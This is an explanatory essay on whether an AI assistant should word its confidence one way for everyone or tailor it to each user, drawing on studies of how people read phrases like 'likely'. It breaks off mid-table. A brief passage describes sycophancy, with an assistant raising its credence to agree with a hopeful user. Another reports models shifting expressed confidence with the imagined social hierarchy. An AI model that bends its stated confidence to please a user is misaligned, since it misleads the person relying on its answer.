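# Should an AI assistant word its confidence the same way for everyone or differently for each user?

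## What is the choice between one wording for everyone and a wording for each user?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so users often can't tell from the prose alone which answers to rely on. Developers therefore want assistants to signal how sure they are. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm of an assistant's errors. Anthropic's corresponding document, *Claude's Constitution*, asks Claude not to convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has.

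An assistant can express its confidence as a number, such as "70%", or as a phrase, such as "possibly", "likely" or "I'm fairly confident", which is what people mostly do in conversation. But readers disagree about what such phrases mean. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can flag doubtful answers, notes wide disagreement over "very confident". A developer can accept this disagreement and give everyone the phrase that suits the average reader, or have the assistant fit the phrase to each user. If the phrase is fitted to each user, two people who ask the same question may get the same answer in different words, even though the assistant is equally sure both times.

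### Credences, words and readings

Philosophers use "credence" to mean a degree of belief, and the textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* treats it as another name for degree of confidence. An assistant's credence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right, before it puts that probability into words. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes one way to estimate this probability, which is to ask the model the same question many times and see how often its answers contradict each other. If seven out of ten answers give 1961 as a birth year, the estimated credence in 1961 is about 70%.

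A credence can itself be badly off, and calibration is the usual check on it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models express doubt, give the standard definition: for every level of confidence p,

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

When a calibrated assistant gives answers with a confidence of 0.45, 45 in 100 of them are right. Checking this requires more than a single answer.

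The words that express a credence are its confidence wording, and a word that weakens a claim, such as "possibly", is a hedge. A wording rule turns credences into words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a simple rule, a fixed table that pairs confidence values with hedges and is the same for every user. The table is based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases. The method estimates the model's confidence in a claim, adds the matching hedge to the sentence and trains the model on the result.

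A reading is the probability that a particular user takes a confidence wording to stand for. A lexicon is a set of phrases with their probabilities. Everyone has a private lexicon, though most people have never written theirs down, and some professions, such as intelligence analysis, have published standard ones.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant whether a museum is open on a public holiday. The assistant answers yes, with 70% confidence. Ana reads "fairly likely" as 50%, "likely" as 60% and "very likely" as 70%. Ben reads each phrase as 20 percentage points higher, so for him they mean 70%, 80% and 90%.

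An assistant with one wording for everyone tells both Ana and Ben that the museum is "likely" to be open. Ana takes this to mean a 60% chance and Ben an 80% chance. The average of their readings is the correct 70%, but Ana's is 10 points too low and Ben's is 10 points too high.

Ana and Ben are invented, but gaps like theirs are common. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which compares the uncertainty language of people and models, collects older measurements of what people mean by these phrases. In a 1967 study, the mean for "likely" was 72%. In a 1982 study, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%, a range wide enough to include Ana and Ben and people who differ more than they do.

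A ten-point misreading leads to the wrong decision only when the user's threshold for acting falls between the assistant's credence and the user's reading of the word. If the trip is worth making only when the museum is at least 65% likely to be open, then at a credence of 70% both should go, but Ana stays at home. If the trip is long and the threshold is 75%, both should stay at home, but Ben goes. With a threshold of 50% or 90%, the misreading changes nothing, because each of them would make the same decision if they knew the assistant's real credence.

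An assistant that knows both lexicons can do better. It tells Ana "very likely" and Ben "fairly likely", and both end near 70%.

A middle option is to choose a wording for each group of users, when the assistant knows only what kind of person it is dealing with. Suppose it classes Ana and Ben as experts, and experts on average read the phrases as Ben does. It then tells both of them "fairly likely". This wording is right for Ben, but it leaves Ana at 50%, further from the truth than if the assistant had ignored her expertise.

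| Wording rule | Ana is told | Ana believes | Ben is told | Ben believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-level | "likely" | 60% | "likely" | 80% |
| Group-tailored (both classed as experts) | "fairly likely" | 50% | "fairly likely" | 70% |
| Individually tailored | "very likely" | 70% | "fairly likely" | 70% |

Population-level wording uses one rule for all users of a language, based on how readers interpret the words on average. Group-tailored wording depends on the category the assistant assigns the user to, such as expert, novice or a nationality. Individually tailored wording is based on how one user interprets the words or behaves. The last two need a user model, which is whatever the assistant stores or infers about a user and uses to shape its answers.

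People who run health campaigns have long faced a similar choice. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication*, a review of that field, distinguishes targeted messages, which are meant for a subgroup that shares some characteristic, from tailored messages, which are meant for one individual. The parallel is only partial, because the content of a tailored health message may change to match what a person wants to know, whereas the assistant gives Ana and Ben the same answer and holds it with the same credence.

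### What tailoring changes and what it leaves alone

The assistant's credence, its wording, and the belief the user ends up with can each differ between Ana's conversation and Ben's. Tailoring changes the wording to bring Ana's and Ben's beliefs closer together, while the credence stays at 70%. If either of them asks for the number behind the phrase, the assistant should say "70%".

An assistant can fail this test, whatever wording it uses, by changing its credence for a bad reason. Suppose Ben adds that he is pretty sure the museum is open, and the assistant moves from 70% to 85% to agree with him. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the user's own uncertainty influenced the model's. The assistant should raise its credence if Ben works at the museum, because his remark is then evidence, but not if he is merely hopeful.

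An assistant can be well calibrated and still mislead. Suppose it labels every answer it holds at 70% "likely", and 70 in 100 of those answers prove right. Its credences are calibrated, but Ana takes "likely" to mean 60% and Ben takes it to mean 80%, so Ana's forecasts are underconfident and Ben's are overconfident. For this sort of reason, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated for a particular user if its text enables that user to make calibrated forecasts. By that standard, an assistant that uses one word for everyone is calibrated for neither Ana nor Ben. It would be calibrated only for an imaginary reader who takes "likely" to mean exactly 70%.

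*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence participants had in those answers after reading a standard explanation. The models' confidence matched the accuracy of the answers much better than the participants' confidence did, and a good part of the participants' error came from their tendency to give high confidence scores. Differences in how people interpret confidence words can't fully explain this, because they would make some people too confident and others not confident enough.

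Part of the problem comes earlier, between the credence and the words. Researchers score that step by comparing a model's confidence in each sentence with the sentence's "decisiveness", meaning how sure it sounds to a reader. In the version that *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) sets out, the score for an answer is

F = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its sentences.

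For the museum answer, Ana's reading gives a score of 1 − |0.6 − 0.7| = 0.9, and Ben's gives the same. The average reading gives a perfect 1, so a test that relies on average readers can't detect that both misunderstood. Many models score far lower. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives typical scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current models on a variant that weights all confidence levels equally, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence. A model like that needs to use phrases consistently before it can benefit from choosing the one that suits Ana.

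### Expertise, culture and trust

Most proposals for tailoring are based on three traits of the user. Two of them, expertise and culture, may change what a word means to someone. A doctor may have learned "likely" from colleagues who use it for a particular range of odds, and a person who learned English as a second language may interpret the word as they would its equivalent in their first. How well either trait predicts a person's interpretation is an empirical question, and tailoring by a category that predicts it poorly leads to the outcome in the middle row of the table above.

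Even if tailored wording helps Ana and Ben both understand that the assistant means 70%, they may trust it differently. Ana may ignore it because she thinks it is usually wrong about museums. Ben, who has never known it to be wrong, may set off without checking the opening hours, which he could have looked up in a minute. Researchers call accepting an assistant's wrong answers over-reliance and rejecting its right ones under-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) treats very high and very low trust as biases that lead to these errors, and proposes that the assistant adapt once trust passes a high or low threshold. For example, the assistant could give a distrustful user more information supporting its recommendation.

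That remedy does not change the confidence wording. An assistant could instead say "almost certain" to Ana to overcome her doubts, but it would then be correcting for her opinion of the assistant, which may be well founded, rather than for how she reads a word.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether personal AI agents remember how their users want to interact, includes a preference for hearing about uncertainty. An assistant could learn from such a preference whether Ana wants doubts mentioned at all, but not that she reads "likely" as 60%.

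### An adviser with a broadcaster's audience

Human experts face the same difficulty, and they handle it differently depending on the size of their audience. A doctor who tells a patient that a drug will "likely" work can notice if the patient takes this as a promise, and rephrase it. A weather service can't do this because it issues one forecast to everyone. Standard wording is therefore the natural choice, and it at least lets listeners compare what they heard.

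An AI assistant talks to people one at a time, as a doctor does. It can ask follow-up questions and, if it keeps a memory, learn from earlier conversations. But its audience is larger than most broadcasters'. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and classes about half of the messages in its sample as "asking", meaning seeking information or clarification to inform a decision. One company sets the wording rule for all of these conversations, so an odd use of "likely" could mislead far more people than the patients of one doctor's practice. Anthropic similarly says that Claude's opinions could have an outsized effect on society because the model talks with so many people at once.

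In a footnote to their ChatGPT study, Chatterji and colleagues distinguish practical guidance, such as a workout plan, which the assistant adapts to the user, from factual information, which "should be the same for all users". The museum's opening hours are factual information, but it's not obvious which category "very likely" belongs to, because the phrase is partly a report of the assistant's confidence and partly a wording chosen for Ana's benefit.

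Assistants don't word their confidence uniformly by default, either. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied only the imagined relationship: an employee answering a boss, a suspect answering an interrogator, a citizen answering a monarch. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or in numbers or not at all. Under a strict hierarchy, they nearly always expressed it, often in both forms. The match between expressed confidence and correctness also varied widely, although the questions were identical. These models are now several generations old, and role-play exaggerates social cues, but the experiment shows that wording can change with the apparent audience even when nobody has designed it to.

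In the same survey, Ulmer and colleagues want a model to use similar expressions for similarly likely events in every conversation, but also to adapt how it expresses uncertainty to each user. These goals are hard to combine, but a model can meet both if it only has to be consistent with each person, so that at 70% Ana always hears "very likely" and Ben always hears "fairly likely". This works as long as users don't share their answers. If Ana forwards hers to Ben, he reads "very likely" as 90%, so a phrase that was accurate for her gives him an estimate 20 points too high, twice the error that the shared word would have caused.

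## How differently do people read the same confidence words, and do expertise or culture predict it?

To measure how differently people read confidence words, researchers need to ask many people what probability they attach to each phrase. Adam Kucharski, a professor of epidemiology, reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the largest earlier open data set he could find had answers from just over a hundred people. He built an online quiz to collect more. Over 5,000 people took it, and in 2026 he released their answers as an open data set called CAPphrase.

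The quiz in Kucharski's *CAPphrase* had two main parts. Participants first saw ten pairs of phrases, such as "likely" and "probable", and chose the phrase in each pair that conveyed the higher probability. Then they typed a number between 0 and 100 for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. At the end they could give their age band, education, country and background in English.

### The spread from phrase to phrase

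Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread for each phrase from the raw answers of 5,174 participants. The table shows ten of the 19 phrases. Its third column leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of readings, and the standard deviation is roughly how far a typical reading is from the average.

| Phrase | Median reading | Middle 80% of readings | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
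| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 6.0 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 11.3 |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% | 18.2 |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 3.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 20.5 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 10.3 |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% | 12.0 |
| Very good chance | 80% | 70–90% | 9.9 |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | 10.9 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 5.8 |

At least one participant in ten took "likely" to mean 60% or less, and at least one in ten took it to mean 85% or more. Those readings are at least 25 points apart, which is more than the 20-point gap between Ana and Ben.

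Participants agreed most on phrases near the two ends of the scale and on "about even", and much less on phrases in between. "Could happen", "might happen" and "may happen" all have a median of 40% and standard deviations of 17 or 18 points, so an assistant that uses one of them tells readers little more than that the event is neither impossible nor certain. Participants agreed least on "realistic possibility", which has a standard deviation of about 20 points, compared with about 10 for "likely". British intelligence analysts officially use the phrase for a 40–50% chance.

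Some of the spread comes from people misreading the phrases. "Highly unlikely" has a larger standard deviation than "unlikely" (12.4 points versus 11.3), even though the middle 80% of its answers cover a narrower range. A few people misreading it as "highly likely" would be enough to cause this. Kucharski's analysis therefore drops any answer more than four standard deviations from the phrase's average, whereas Thimons kept all answers.

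Rounding also makes the estimates less precise. More than half were multiples of 10, almost a third ended in 5, and one participant in five rounded every answer. Someone who types 75 may not distinguish it from 73 or 78, so a difference of two or three points between two people means very little, though the same difference between the averages of two large groups can be real.

The participants were also not representative of the public. They chose to take a quiz about probability words, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most people. English was the first language of 3,993 of them, 2,018 lived in the United Kingdom and 1,436 in the United States. Thimons also describes the sample as highly educated. The general public could well disagree more than these participants did, and its averages may differ too. When YouGov's *How likely is likely?* asked Britons about 16 words,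 "likely" averaged 6.65 out of 10, compared with 72.6% in the quiz. Part of that six-point difference may come from the different answer scale, but it's still a reason not to assume the quiz averages apply to everyone.

### Agreement on the order of the words

People who give different numbers for a word might not disagree about the word at all. Perhaps they just use the percentage scale differently, so that a cautious person writes 65 and a bolder one writes 75 for the same feeling of confidence. The paired choices help here because they involve no numbers. In *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis that the AI model Claude Fable 5 produced without human steering and with its code on show, a standard statistical model turns the 51,740 choices into a ranking. The model, called Bradley–Terry, gives each phrase a strength s, and the chance that a participant picks phrase i over phrase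 j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

Participants choose two equally strong phrases equally often, and their choices become more one-sided as the gap in strength widens. The resulting ranking is almost identical to the ranking by median number, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 would be a perfect match). As a group, participants share an order of the phrases, but they can't separate all of them. They chose "likely" over "probable" in only 53% of 473 direct comparisons.

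Individuals can order phrases differently even when the order for the group as a whole is stable. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995), a review of half a century of research, describes the pair's 1985 experiment, in which some people ranked the same phrases in opposite orders. This suggests that people disagree about more than how to use numbers. It also makes real users harder to serve than Ana and Ben, who agree on the order and differ by 20 points on every phrase. An assistant that knows how Ana reads "likely" can work out how she reads the other phrases, but with a real user it might have to learn about "probable" separately.

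Participants also contradicted themselves. Claude's analysis compares each person's choices between paired phrases with the numbers that person gave those phrases. When someone had rated two phrases within five points of each other, their choice matched their numbers only 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the ratings were more than 40 points apart, the match was 99%. Carelessness alone would have produced mistakes at every distance, so this suggests that people were paying attention but had trouble telling similar phrases apart. Kucharski also showed everyone one pair twice, with the order of the phrases reversed. In an interview for the BBC's *How likely is ‘likely’?* (2026), he said that people flipped "somewhat arbitrarily" on close pairs such as "might happen" and "could happen".

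### How much one person's reading moves

These contradictions matter for tailoring because an assistant can learn only the part of Ana's reading that stays the same from one day to the next. If her reading of a phrase is the average reading, plus a lasting personal difference, plus a wobble that changes each time, then across many people

total variance = variance between people + variance within a person.

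Perfect individual tailoring could remove the variance that comes from consistent differences between people, but not the variance that comes from one person reading the same word differently at different times. If most of the variance came from that inconsistency, there would be little point in learning how each user reads confidence words.

CAPphrase can't separate variation between people from variation within a person, because each participant gave a number for each phrase only once. Budescu and Wallsten list three older, smaller experiments that asked people repeatedly, one with psychology graduate students and faculty, one with army personnel and one with children aged 9 to 15. In all three, answers varied far more between people than within a person.

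A 1988 experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten seems to point the other way. Twenty people described the chances on 11 spinners, six times each, in their own words. In about half of the cases, the probabilities that a word described varied more within one person's use than between people. But these participants were choosing words, not reading them, and together they produced 111 different phrases for the 11 spinners. Someone with that many phrases to choose from may call a 70% chance "likely" in the morning and "pretty good" in the afternoon without changing what they take "likely" to mean. The reading experiments are therefore a better guide to how users will understand an assistant. The 1988 result is mainly a problem for an assistant that tries to infer Ana's lexicon from the words she uses.

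Even on a single occasion, a word covers a range of probabilities for most people. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, measured these ranges one person at a time. They showed participants pairs of spinners and asked which one a phrase described better, and by how much. From the answers they built what they call a membership function, written μ(p), which is 0 for a probability that the phrase doesn't fit at all, 1 for a perfect example and something in between for the rest. In later work, Budescu and Wallsten use a weighted average to locate the centre of a phrase's meaning:

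W = ∫ p μ(p) dp / ∫ μ(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

Suppose Ben's function for "likely" rises in a straight line from 0 at a 60% chance to 1 at 80%, then falls back to 0 at 100%. Its centre W is 80%, the single number he would give in a quiz. At 70% the function has a value of 0.5, so "likely" is a passable description of a 70% chance for him. If Ana's function has the same shape but is centred on 60%, its value at 70% is also 0.5.

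On this view, the shared word does less harm than the 20-point gap suggests, because neither Ana nor Ben would say the assistant had used the wrong word. But Budescu and Wallsten assume that people keep a phrase vague for as long as they can and narrow it to a small range or a single value when they must decide, since "one can have imprecise opinions, but one cannot take imprecise actions." They consider this assumption reasonable but offer no direct proof of it. If it's right, the full gap between Ana and Ben returns when they decide about the trip.

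When Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could stand for, the typical gap was about 10 points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". People also differed in the shape of their functions, which show how well a phrase fits each probability. In a 1990 study by Budescu and Wallsten, 44% of the functions for "very good chance" peaked below certainty and then fell, while another 44% kept rising toward certainty. A reader with the second pattern has no reason to take "very good chance" as a hint that the speaker is less than certain.

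The same study gives a rough idea of how often people understand probability phrases as intended despite all this. One participant saw a spinner and described the chance in words, and another used the description to bid for a gamble. In about half of the cases, judging by the bidder's own membership functions, the phrase described the probability the first participant had in mind either perfectly or better than any other phrase that participant used. Budescu and Wallsten call this remarkable, given how many different phrases people used. That rate isn't very reassuring for an assistant that answers questions about medicine or money.

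### The subject of the sentence

Participants in the quiz read the phrases with no event attached. But an assistant's answers are about something specific, such as a museum or a medicine, and the event changes how people interpret the words.

The best-documented influence is the base rate, meaning how common the event is. In an experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, people gave "probable" a higher number when it referred to snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. In a larger version with nine phrases, people's numbers averaged more than 11 percentage points higher for common events than for rare ones. The difference was bigger for phrases such as "likely" and "possible" than for "improbable" and similar phrases.

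The number of possible outcomes has a similar effect. People thought "even chance" best fitted 50% when there were two possible outcomes and 25% when there were four. An assistant may call one of four possible diagnoses "likely" only because it's much more probable than any of the other three, but the user may think its probability is above 50%.

The evidence is mixed on how an outcome's severity affects the way people read probability phrases. Weber and Hilton (1990) found that people attached higher probabilities to the same phrase when the medical outcome was worse. Merz and colleagues (1991) found that people attached lower probabilities to some phrases when the outcome was worse, and cancer patients in a third study read the phrases similarly whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death. Budescu and Wallsten suggest the results likely conflict because serious illnesses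 are usually rarer than mild ones. A reader may raise the number because an illness is dreadful and also lower it because the illness is rare, and an experiment with realistic cases has trouble separating the two effects.

Whether an outcome is welcome also affects how people read a phrase. People tended to read the same phrase as a higher probability when it predicted that a child would pass a test than when it predicted a failure, and most participants in two lottery experiments did something similar with wins and losses. When one person picked a phrase and another read it, the reader's number was generally closer to 50% than the sender had intended. An assistant that used "very likely" to mean what people mean when they say it would therefore sound less confident than its designer planned to nearly everyone.

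Seeing a confidence phrase in context can make readers disagree more about what it means. In Beyth-Marom (1982), a group of political forecasters gave numbers to 14 phrases, first in isolation and then inside paragraphs from their own organisation's reports, and for most of the phrases they disagreed more the second time. Budescu and Wallsten report one of her suggested explanations, that people mixed their own judgement of the events into their reading of the phrase. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about language is disagreement about the world. Suppose Ben knows that museums in his city nearly always open on public holidays. If the assistant says a museum is "likely" to open on a holiday and he ends up at 85%, he may have understood the word and added what he knows, in which case a different word would be the wrong remedy.

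All this makes the quiz figures a poor guide to how a particular answer will come across, but it gives no reason to treat users differently. Because the assistant knows what the question is about, it can choose a stronger word for a rare event and a weaker one for a common event. This rule is more complicated than a fixed table, but it's the same for every user.

### The language of the conversation

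Language is the easiest group difference to act on, because the assistant can tell which language the user is writing in without a user model. It also has to choose separate words for each language.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether confidence words have the same effect in different languages. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people bilingual in that language and English did the task in both languages. They saw a geography question and only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and said whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. The questions were very hard, such as the capital of Kiribati, so that people couldn't answer from their own knowledge.

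Participants relied on replies containing strong markers (phrases that express near certainty) in 54.5% of cases in French, 61.9% in German, 66.3% in English and 78.9% in Japanese. They relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones for every kind of marker, including those expressing doubt.

Rathi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on earlier linguistic work, which found that Japanese speakers routinely use "I think" and "maybe". When hedging is routine, a hedge tells readers less about how uncertain the speaker is, and they may reasonably ignore it. An assistant that translated its English hedges word for word could therefore be appropriately cautious in English but sound too confident in Japanese.

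The range from 54.5% to 78.9% compares different people as well as different languages. The French figure comes from French–English bilinguals and the Japanese figure from Japanese–English bilinguals, while the English figure is an average over all three groups. A cleaner comparison uses the same person's answers in two languages. Compared with English, participants relied on strong markers less in German, more in Japanese, and about as much in French. The low French figure may therefore mean that the people in the French group were warier in both languages. Each person also saw only five strong phrases per language, so an unusually forceful or weak set could shift the result.

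The experiment measured reliance, but participants never said what probability they took a phrase to express. Someone could read a Japanese hedge as 60% and still rely on the answer because looking it up wasn't worth the trouble. The experiment therefore shows that similar phrases lead to different behaviour in different languages, but not whether the meaning of the phrases is the cause.

Rathi and colleagues took their phrases from GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all released in 2024, and also measured how often these models were wrong when they used a strong marker. For GPT-4o, this was 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying each error rate by the reliance rate for the same language gives the chance that a person relies on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain, which was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Although GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English,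 its Japanese users would have been more likely to rely on a wrong answer when it sounded certain. We can't infer much about the models of late 2026 from these error rates. The finding that people react differently in two languages they know well doesn't depend on the model in the same way.

Budescu and Wallsten wrote in 1995 that experiments in many languages and cultures had shown no appreciable differences in the size or direction of their results, although they thought a careful search for differences would be worthwhile. This doesn't directly contradict the newer findings, because general patterns, such as wide disagreement and strong effects of context, can hold everywhere while particular words differ. Rathi and colleagues also make a claim about how people speak, rather than how they read, which is that German speakers use more strong markers. They base it partly on a cross-national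 study by Doupnik and Richter (2003). Such a habit might lead German readers to discount strong wording, and the bilinguals did rely less on strong markers in German, but the Japanese result shows that a designer would have to test this for each language.

### Nationality, age and education

Someone who writes to an assistant in English may come from Leeds or Osaka, and unless they say so, the assistant has to guess their nationality from their name, their spelling or the time of day. Even a correct guess could lead to the wrong wording. In the bilingual study, Japanese speakers reacted differently to confidence words depending on which language they were reading, so "Japanese" wording might not suit a Japanese user in an English conversation.

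CAPphrase allows a comparison within one language. Kucharski used a beta regression, a model for quantities between 0 and 1, to see how readings varied with age, education, country and English background. He adjusted for the phrase, its position in the quiz and each person's general tendency to give high or low numbers. American participants' estimates were about 1.03 times as high as British ones, and those of people aged 55 to 64 were about 0.97 times as high as those of people aged 35 to 44. Kucharski also found a trend with education, and told the BBC that people with more degrees tended to be slightly more pessimistic. He described these effects as small, a matter of a few percent.

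With over 5,000 participants, a difference that small can be statistically significant without being useful, and Kucharski asks whether a factor of 1.03 matters in practice. For "likely", the British average is 71.5% and the American average is about 73.7%. That two-point gap is a fifth of the average shift that Wallsten and colleagues found between common and rare events.

The regression could still miss some patterns. As Kucharski describes it, the model applies a single shift to each group across all 19 phrases. If a group read low phrases as higher than other people do and high phrases as lower, the two differences would partly cancel and the group would look average. Hardin (2026), in *How Likely is ‘Likely’?*, noticed a slight tendency of this kind among participants who weren't fluent in English, perhaps because people who are unsure of a word pick a number nearer the middle. But only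 40 participants described themselves as not fluent, which is far too few to base a wording rule on.

TidyTuesday's *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), the page where a weekly data-analysis project shared CAPphrase, warns users not to draw conclusions about causes. An assistant could use any reliable pattern to tailor its wording, whatever the cause. The main obstacle to tailoring is that people chose whether to take the quiz, so the results can't establish that a pattern holds for the assistant's own users. The Americans who found Kucharski's quiz may differ from the Britons who found it in ways unrelated to nationality.

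### Doctors and forecasters

Expertise sounds more promising, since doctors may have picked up shared meanings at work that patients don't know.

In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), physicians, medical students and other medical professionals put percentages on 12 phrases describing the chance that a patient has a certain symptom. The three groups' median readings were almost the same, so years of practice apparently did little to change the typical reading. Because everyone in the study worked or studied in medicine, the result can't show how doctors differ from patients.

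Brun and Teigen (1988), a study in Budescu and Wallsten's review, found that doctors agreed with one another about what confidence words meant more than parents of young children did. Timmermans (1994), also in the review, found that experienced and less experienced hospital doctors read phrases about symptoms similarly. But the review also cites many studies in which readers, including some experts working within their own field, disagreed considerably.

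Greater agreement among doctors does not by itself justify choosing different confidence words for them. If doctors and parents interpret a word the same way on average, and doctors' interpretations just vary less, the best word for a doctor is also the best word for a parent. Knowing that the user is a doctor would only make the assistant more confident that its word will be understood. Tailoring words to groups requires the groups' average interpretations to differ, and none of these findings establishes such a difference between doctors and patients.

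Weather forecasters are a stronger test, because their employer defined the words for them. Under the American National Weather Service's rules at the time, a forecaster could write "chance" of rain only for a probability of 30%, 40% or 50%. When Wallsten and two colleagues asked such forecasters to interpret the word in medical sentences, their answers depended on the base rate of the event rather than the official meaning. On average, they read a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken as 39%, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot as 18%.

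A label such as "expert" is therefore too broad. A weather forecaster may need special wording for a question about rain but not for one about vaccines, and a cardiologist who asks about museum opening hours is in the same position as Ana. An interest in forecasting doesn't give people shared meanings either. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a training workshop run by Good Judgment, a forecasting company, where participants put a number on the "fair chance" of success that American military chiefs gave a plan to topple Castro in 1961. Their answers ran from 15% to 75%.

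### From a group average to one person

How much a group label helps depends on how far apart the groups' average readings are compared with the spread inside each group. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by d points, the share of the variance that the label accounts for is

share = (d/2)² / total variance.

In the quiz figures for "likely", the gap d between the American and British averages is about 2.2 points and the total variance is about 106, so nationality explains 1% of the variance. An assistant that knew each user's nationality for certain would cut the standard deviation of its errors from 10.3 points to about 10.2. If the readings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would read "likely" as higher than a randomly chosen Briton would about 56% of the time. The estimate of the gap is rough because it applies an average factor of 1.03 to one phrase, but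 even a gap twice as large would explain only about 4% of the variance.

Nationality is a weak predictor, and it is weaker still when the assistant has to guess it. If the assistant guesses correctly four times in five, one in five of the people it treats as American is British, and vice versa, so the averages of the two guessed groups are only 1.3 points apart. The share of the variance explained falls from 1% for actual nationality to about 0.4% for guessed nationality.

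Combining labels such as age and country improves the prediction a little. If their effects add up, Americans aged 35 to 44 and Britons aged 55 to 64 differ by about four points on average in how they read "likely", which is still less than half the standard deviation. Two groups' averages would have to be about ten points apart for group membership to explain a quarter of the variance, and Kucharski found nothing close to that for any of the groups whose figures he gives.

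The language of the conversation has a larger effect, but it is still a poor guide to what one person will do. In all four languages, participants relied on a strongly worded reply more often than not, so the best guess is that any given person will rely on it, whether the conversation is in French or Japanese. A developer setting the level of caution for a million Japanese conversations can still use the difference between languages, because individual variation averages out over that many people.

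A label can also make the guess about one person worse, as "expert" did for Ana. If the assistant learned that she was American, it would raise its estimate of her reading of "likely" from the quiz average of 72.6% to 73.7%, further from the 60% she actually takes it to mean.

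## How does one wording for everyone work?

Using one wording for everyone requires a lexicon that suits readers as a group. To build one, researchers ask a sample of people what each phrase means to them, then divide the scale from 0% to 100% among the phrases according to the answers. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues) tried the peak-value and membership-function methods of dividing the scale. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) later applied both to answers from about 800 members of the public.

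### From readings to ranges

Participants give the lowest and highest probabilities each phrase could stand for, along with a best estimate. The peak-value method uses only the best estimates. It counts how many people chose each number for each phrase and puts the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where their counts are equal.

Suppose 100 people give these best estimates for three phrases (the numbers are invented).

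| Best estimate | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About even" | 90 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Likely" | 3 | 4 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| "Very likely" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 23 | 10 |

At 55%, "about even" beats "likely" by six people to four, but at 60% "likely" beats "about even" by 13 to three. At 75%, "likely" beats "very likely" by 20 to ten, but at 80% it loses by 15 to 22. In steps of five points, "likely" therefore covers the range from 60% to 75%.

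Of the 100 people, 68 have a best estimate for "likely" inside that range. Stretching the range to 80% would include 15 of the other 32, but "very likely" would then no longer cover 80%, which is what 22 people take it to mean. No other boundary would satisfy more readers.

The membership-function method uses all three numbers to draw a simple triangular membership function for each person and phrase. With L for the lowest number, B for the best estimate and U for the highest,

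μ(p) = (p − L) / (B − L) between L and B,
μ(p) = (U − p) / (U − B) between B and U,

and μ(p) = 0 everywhere else. Researchers average these values over everyone in the sample and assign each probability to the phrase with the highest average. In a sample of just Ana and Ben, whose functions for "likely" are both at 0.5 for a 70% chance, 70% would go to "likely" unless another phrase had a higher average there.

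The method used to build a lexicon can change which phrase an assistant uses. Ho and colleagues built two lexicons from the same Americans' answers, about 340 for each of four phrases. In the peak-value lexicon, "likely" covers 45–65% and "very likely" starts at 65%. In the membership-function lexicon, "likely" covers 40–75%. An assistant that is 70% sure would therefore say "very likely" under the first lexicon and "likely" under the second.

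Both ranges for "likely" also start lower than most people would expect, probably mainly because the lexicon had only four phrases ("very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely"), so "unlikely" and "likely" had to share the middle of the scale. Ho and colleagues built a second lexicon with intelligence analysts, who treated "probably" as a synonym of "likely". That lexicon included "even chance", and its range for "probably" was 50–80% by the membership-function method. The range of a phrase therefore depends on which other phrases the assistant may use, and a developer who adds or removes one has to redraw the boundaries.

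### Lexicons set by decree

The best-known official lexicons did not start from readers' answers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines phrases such as "very likely" for its reports. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and Britain's Defence Intelligence has its own standard. According to Ho and colleagues, neither intelligence lexicon was based on systematic research.

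| Lexicon | "Likely" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|
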